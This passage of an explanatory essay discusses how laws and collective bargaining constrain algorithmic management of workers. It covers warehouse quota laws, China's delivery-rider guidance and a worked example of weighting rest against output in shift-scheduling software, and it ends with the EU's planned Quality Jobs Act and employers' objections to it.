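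Enforcement began slowly. In roughly the first year, New York's labour department received 28 complaints, closed five without a citation and was still investigating the rest. Minnesota fined Amazon $10,500, which is too little to change how a company of that size sets its targets.

New York then went further with its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which came into force in June 2025 (Khafagy, 2025, *New Labor Laws Bring Safety Protections to NYS Warehouse and Retail Workers*). While the bill awaited the governor's signature, Bloomberg Law reported that it would require consultation with workers' representatives and an outside expert, such as an industrial engineer, on a reasonable speed. An engineer can properly measure how long heavy goods take to pick, which the picker's scanner cannot do. Marc Wulfraat, a warehouse consultant, said that unionised warehouses already worked this way.

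Nobody seems to have published a study on whether these laws have slowed work or reduced injuries. Researchers could compare warehouses just above and just below 100 employees, or track injury rates as states adopted their laws. Amazon would complicate both comparisons because it employs so many warehouse workers that a change in its policy could look like an effect of the law. For now, supporters can point to the laws' aims and opponents to their burdens. Bill Wahoff, another lawyer for employers, called the laws "a lot more intrusive" than most workplace safety laws and thought they would be hard to reconcile with same-day delivery.

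### China and the strictest algorithm

In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other national bodies issued guidance telling food-delivery platforms not to assess riders by "the strictest algorithm". It told them to choose a standard nearer the middle and allow more time for deliveries.

Suppose five riders cover the same route in 22, 25, 28, 31 and 39 minutes. If a platform makes the fastest time its standard, it will count the other four riders as late. If it uses the middle time, 28 minutes, only two are late. But suppose each rider then saves three minutes by jumping red lights. The middle time falls to 25 minutes, and if the platform recalculates its standard, two riders are late again. The middle time is a gentler standard at first, but it can still tighten as riders speed up. To prevent the standard from becoming unsafe, the platform would also need a minimum time based on a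 safe riding speed.

Meituan, the largest of these platforms, explained in September 2021 that its system made four estimates of each delivery time and gave the rider the longest one. In 2025 it said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of the year. Both changes address the riders' complaints, but a company's description of its rules is not evidence that riders have slowed down. Riders may still hurry without fines, to fit in more orders.

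### Giving the software another goal

These rules all restrain systems designed for speed. CEPS would start with the design, because it argues that the fault lies in what the software optimises. Most scheduling programs already work within the employer's constraints, such as a cost ceiling or a minimum number of staff, and CEPS points out that they can include workers' interests in the same way. Workers could rate the tasks they like or want to learn, name preferred colleagues, and set a range of weekly hours or a minimum rest between shifts. Programs in hospitals and schools already include some such goals. Mathematicians call the general method *multi-objective optimisation*, which means finding the best balance between several goals instead of the highest score on one.

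For example, a warehouse needs two pickers on Monday's late shift, which ends at 22:00, and two on Tuesday's early shift, which starts at 6:00. Four people are available, and the program predicts how many items each would pick.

| Picker | Monday late | Tuesday early |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 760 | 740 |
| Ben | 720 | 710 |
| Carla | 650 | 690 |
| Dev | 620 | 640 |

If the program only maximises items picked, it gives both shifts to Ana and Ben, who pick 2,930 in total and have eight hours between shifts to travel home, sleep and come back. If the firm requires 11 hours' rest between shifts, nobody can work both. The best roster then has Ana and Ben on Monday and Carla and Dev on Tuesday, and the total falls by 120 items, or about 4 per cent, to 2,810.

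The firm could instead subtract a fixed number of items from a roster's score for each short rest. That number is a *weight*, and it determines which roster scores highest.

| Roster | Short rests | Items | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 50 | Score at weight 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben work both shifts | 2 | 2,930 | **2,910** | 2,830 | 2,630 |
| Ana works both, Ben late, Carla early | 1 | 2,910 | 2,900 | **2,860** | 2,760 |
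| Ana and Ben late, Carla and Dev early | 0 | 2,810 | 2,810 | 2,810 | **2,810** |

Sparing Ben the short night lowers output by only 20 items, because Carla is nearly as quick as he is on the early shift. Sparing Ana as well lowers it by another 100. With a weight below 20, both Ben and Ana get a short night. With a weight between 20 and 100, only Ana does, and with a higher weight, neither does. A firm could truthfully announce that its software considers workers' rest and then set the weight at 10, which would leave the roster unchanged.

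The predicted figures for Tuesday assume that Ana and Ben will be as quick after a short night as after a long one. If a short night slowed them by 15 per cent, the first roster would produce about 2,710 items and the second about 2,800, so the fully rested roster would be better on output alone. A program can't detect such a slowdown if its records don't show how long people rested before each shift.

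### Who sets the weights

A weight of 50 means that the firm will accept a short night for a picker in return for more than 50 extra items. An engineer can calculate the consequences of that choice, but what a night's rest is worth is not an engineering question. CEPS wants workers' representatives to help decide how to weigh such criteria against cost and productivity before the firm buys or builds the system. It argues that this would make the trade-off explicit, and that workers know things about the job that are missing from the data. It also wants employers to test systems for their effects on autonomy, predictability and fairness, and to keep monitoring them once they are in use.

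The four pickers might not agree on a weight. If each shift pays $160, the first roster gives Ana and Ben $320 each and the other two nothing, while the last gives everyone $160. Ana may prefer the money to the sleep, and Dev may support the rest rule mainly because it gets him a shift. Asking each person for their preferences doesn't resolve this conflict, so they need a procedure for making decisions that bind them all.

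German employees can have a say through a works council, a body they elect to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor people's behaviour or performance, whether or not the technology uses AI. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The right covers monitoring technology rather than the pace of work itself, but a council can make its agreement depend on how managers will use the figures. For example, it could accept the warehouse scanners for planning but refuse to let managers dismiss anyone on the basis of individual rates.

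CEPS singles out a 2021 reform, the Works Council Modernisation Act, which strengthened councils' rights over AI and let them call in outside technical experts. The experts matter because someone who can't tell what a weight of 10 would do to the roster can hardly negotiate over it. But a workplace has a council only if its employees elect one, and a council may agree to a bad target.

### Consultation or bargaining

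An employer that consults its staff must listen to them but may then do as it planned. In bargaining, it needs their agreement, or it faces a strike or the legal procedure for a deadlock. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence. By then the firm has usually signed the contract, and changing the objective may cost more than anyone will pay. They want collective bargaining to cover whether to introduce a system and how to design it.

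They also argue against relying on privacy law, because a firm can collect its data lawfully, store it securely and delete it on time, and still set a target that exhausts people. The French scanner case nearly illustrated this, since the court ruled on the indicators and the storage without having to decide how fast anyone should work.

Some experimental evidence supports involving workers, though only through consultation. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the software's productivity gains and improved job quality. This suggests that the choice between output and decent work is not always as stark as in the roster, where avoiding each short night meant completing fewer items. But three firms is a very small sample, and consultation has legal force in Germany. Managers there may take workers' answers more seriously than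 managers elsewhere, who can ignore them. The result is encouraging for consultation but doesn't show that bargaining would do better.

Consultation was already common in the firms the OECD surveyed, yet most managers who used the software had seen problems with it. This is consistent with Aloisi and De Stefano's complaint that consultation often comes too late, but also with the possibility that consultation had prevented worse problems.

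Bargaining takes time, and it favours people who are already represented. If Ana and Ben were the only union members, for example, an agreement might protect their extra shifts. Bargaining also needs an organised workforce. When Bloomberg Law reported on the quota laws in 2024, only one of Amazon's American warehouses had a union.

Outside the workplace, the people affected usually have no one to bargain for them. The staff of a benefits office may have a works council or union that might win them 12 minutes for each file instead of three. Claimants would get more careful decisions but might wait longer, and they would have had no vote on the change. Green's proposal that the public or its representatives should approve an agency's oversight plans comes closest to giving them a vote. An agency could also add claimants' advisers and former claimants to the group that sets its targets, though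 a few volunteers can't represent all claimants.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Platform Work Directive covers app-based workers, and the European Commission plans to extend some of these protections to employees in general. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a Quality Jobs Act in September 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first round of consultation, in December 2025 and January 2026. A second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. One of its five subjects was algorithmic management and AI. The Commission wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring.

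In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask for legislation. Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, that members wanted rules on transparency, human oversight and consultation that would also protect workers' autonomy and mental health. Pape notes that the AI Act places fewer duties on employers who use high-risk systems than on the companies that supply them, and that the GDPR leaves room for argument over which kinds of monitoring are lawful.

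The Commission had not adopted a proposal by 9 December 2026, but it planned to do so on 15 December, and drafts had leaked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, reports that the drafts would forbid employers to use AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Governments could allow exceptions, such as tracking fatigue in dangerous jobs. Governments would also have to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups about it. The text could still change before adoption.

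A ban of this kind works differently from a quota law because it removes the metric, so no one can set a target for it. California's Assembly Bill 1883, from 2026, addresses a similar subject, the monitoring of workers' emotions and neural data. Exceptions for safety are reasonable, since a headset that detects a crane driver falling asleep could save lives. But the same signal also reveals lapses in concentration, which a manager could treat as poor performance. The bank that installed a device to check its computers' response times ended up using it to time its employees. An exception for fatigue therefore needs a rule on who can see the readings and what they may do with them.

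Unions were unhappy before the Commission had published anything. In July, industriAll Europe carried a statement in which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the proposals not ambitious enough and said that only binding legislation would work. In December, unions asked the Commission to rework the draft, according to the headline of Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review and require employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use. Employers would also have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software bought from others.

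In August, *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) said that the Commission might propose a single directive or several separate measures. The Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to approve any proposal. Each country would then have to put a directive into national law, and most governments were late in doing so with the Platform Work Directive.

### The employers' case against new rules

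Employers' organisations say that Europe already has enough law on AI at work. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers across the continent, lists ten EU laws that govern it, and argues that further laws would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and unsuitable as a model, because lawmakers wrote it for a very particular type of company. It would prefer a single guide to the existing requirements, lower compliance costs for small firms and more investment in skills.

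BDA's *AI at work* (2026), from the main German employers' association, adds that algorithmic management is much older than AI and includes ordinary shift planning and quality control. A badly drafted law could therefore burden a bakery that plans its week with a spreadsheet. BDA also cites a 2023 survey in which 85 per cent of German companies saw data protection as the biggest obstacle to using AI, and 81 per cent feared further legal restrictions. The survey shows that companies worry about regulation, but it doesn't measure what a limit on quotas would cost them, and their fears may be a poor guide to how a law would work in practice.

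The OECD's comparison of managers gives the employers some support, since it attributed Europe's lower use of algorithmic management partly to regulation. Whether that is a loss depends on which uses the law discouraged. Software that helps penalize poor performance was common in the American firms and rare in the European ones, and many workers would count that difference as a success.

The employers are also right that existing law can restrict algorithms even when it doesn't mention them. The EU's Working Time Directive generally requires 11 hours' rest in each day, so a European warehouse could not normally use the first roster. According to BDA, the EU's main safety directive already obliges employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technology. But neither directive sets a maximum number of items an hour. The general duty to keep people safe could in principle cover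 a dangerous pace, but an inspector would face much the same problem of proof as in Washington.

BusinessEurope and the unions are closer on risk assessment than they sound. BusinessEurope accepts that employers should assess psychosocial and ergonomic risks, and suggests that the Commission clarify that current safety law already requires this. Speed targets create both kinds of risk, through stress from deadlines and strain from repeated lifting. If employers had to assess these risks before setting a quota, and show the assessment to workers' representatives, unions would have some of what they want without a new set of rules for algorithms.

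Like Aloisi and De Stefano, BDA prefers collective agreements, which it says suit each industry better than EU law can. The two sides disagree about firms that have no such agreement. BusinessEurope opposes any compulsory minimum on the share of workers covered by collective agreements and argues that employers and unions must be free to decide for themselves. In a warehouse without a union or a works council, that freedom lets the employer alone set the weights, unless the law sets a minimum that the software may not trade away.
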